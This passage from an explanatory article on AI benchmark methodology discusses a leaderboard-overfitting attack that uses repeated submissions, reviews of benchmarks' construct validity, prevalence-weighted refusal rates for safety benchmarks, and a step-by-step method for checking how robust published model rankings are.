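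In their worst-case result, the number of test items needed to keep the best scores accurate after k submissions grows in proportion to log k if the number of criteria is fixed. It grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the order of √k, which takes only about log k criteria. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

They also attacked four real benchmarks. They scored all submissions on the same part of each benchmark's items and held out another part for a final check. Each submission was a router, a program that sends each prompt to one of two language models. The routers chose at random, so any that did unusually well were lucky. The attacker kept the promising ones and combined them by majority vote into a final router. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

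| Benchmark | False winners when the attacker sees only new overall records | False winners when the attacker sees task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (first version) | 61.2% | 100% |

The attacker saw task scores only for routers that no earlier submission had equalled or beaten on every task. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial.

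The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, far more than a developer would normally make. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Earlier checks of image benchmarks and of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little serious overfitting, but they mostly concerned single scores. Hiding the profile isn't a complete defence, because false winners were common on three of the four benchmarks in the table even when only overall records were shown.

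Requiring a larger improvement before releasing task scores somewhat reduces false winners. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point cut them from 93.2% to 66.8%, but larger margins also hide real progress.

Publishing the profiles of released models is still worthwhile, because masking affects anyone who relies on an overall score, while this attack needs thousands of deliberate submissions. Organisers can reduce the risk of the attack by limiting how often each developer submits and by checking a new leader on fresh items before announcing it.

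### How often do developers justify their benchmarks?

A stable ranking is of little use if the tests measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability or behaviour the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

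Even the 53.4% is a generous count, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

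*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Just 38% tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 34% stated which risks they left out. Most (79%) used pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure, and 17% distinguished between more and less severe harms.

A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations, and they use Claude 3 Haiku as an example. Two of the paper's products don't follow from its formula, so the last column here gives corrected values.

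| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated share of all requests that are harmful and not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.90% |

The model refuses requests for sexual content more often than requests about violence, but it would still answer about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones because it would receive far more of them. This estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests at the same rate as the test prompts, and it doesn't account for severity. An organiser could use it as one of several sets of weights.

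Scores can also provide evidence about validity. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from benchmarks of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Model rankings by accuracy on the bias test BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark invalid, since two developers may have good reasons to define "bias" differently, but they should then say how their definitions differ.

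### How to check a published ranking

A reader with the score table can do most of these checks in a spreadsheet:

1. List the tasks, the number of items in each and the weight each one carries. Look for tasks that test nearly the same thing.
2. Leave out each task in turn and recalculate the order.
3. Vary the weights, first slightly and then to match the intended use.
4. Look for intervals for the ranks. If there are none, estimate how large a gap chance could produce.
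5. Read the full profile of each leading model, starting with its worst categories.
6. Find out how the testers prepared each model, including any training, the prompts, the harness and the marking rules.

Giskard's *Phare LLM Benchmark* (2025), which tests safety and security, offers a small example. Its preliminary results from March 2025 give each model three module scores and their average. The table shows the top four models, and each of its last three columns gives the mean with one module left out.

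| Model | Module scores | Average | Without the first | Without the second | Without the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.1, 96.8, 78.0 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 92.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.0, 95.4, 65.8 | 82.7 | 80.6 | 76.4 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.5, 86.5, 70.7 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.1, 95.4, 40.4 | 75.6 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 93.2 |

Leaving out the first or second module doesn't change the order, but leaving out the third moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fourth to first of these four.

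Varying the weights shows that Gemini's first place is fairly secure. If the first two modules keep equal weights, Sonnet overtakes Gemini only when the third module's weight falls from a third of the total to below about 3%. Llama's lead over Sonnet is much less secure, and reverses once that weight falls below about 29%. Both results follow from the profile, in which Sonnet has the best score on the first module and by far the worst on the third. Sonnet is therefore a poor choice for anyone who cares about the third module, whatever its average.

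For the fourth check, HELM Capabilities is a useful case. Its top two models had mean scores of about 0.68 over five tasks, only 0.005 apart, and Xu and colleagues used at most 1,000 items per task. If we treat the answers as independent and each task as having 1,000 items, the standard error of a difference between two such means is

√(2 × 0.68 × 0.32 / (5 × 1,000)) = 0.009

The gap is about half that, so it is weak evidence that the first model is better. Mistakes shared by the two models would make the standard error smaller, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

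HELM Capabilities also reports the prompting details a reader needs for the last check. On the two multiple-choice tasks, Xu and colleagues asked models to reason before answering and gave them no solved examples. They used the official prompt templates for four tasks, but MMLU-Pro had no official template for this kind of prompt, so they used the one from GPQA. Anyone who suspects this choice favoured a particular model can read the raw prompts on the leaderboard and rerun the test with a different template.
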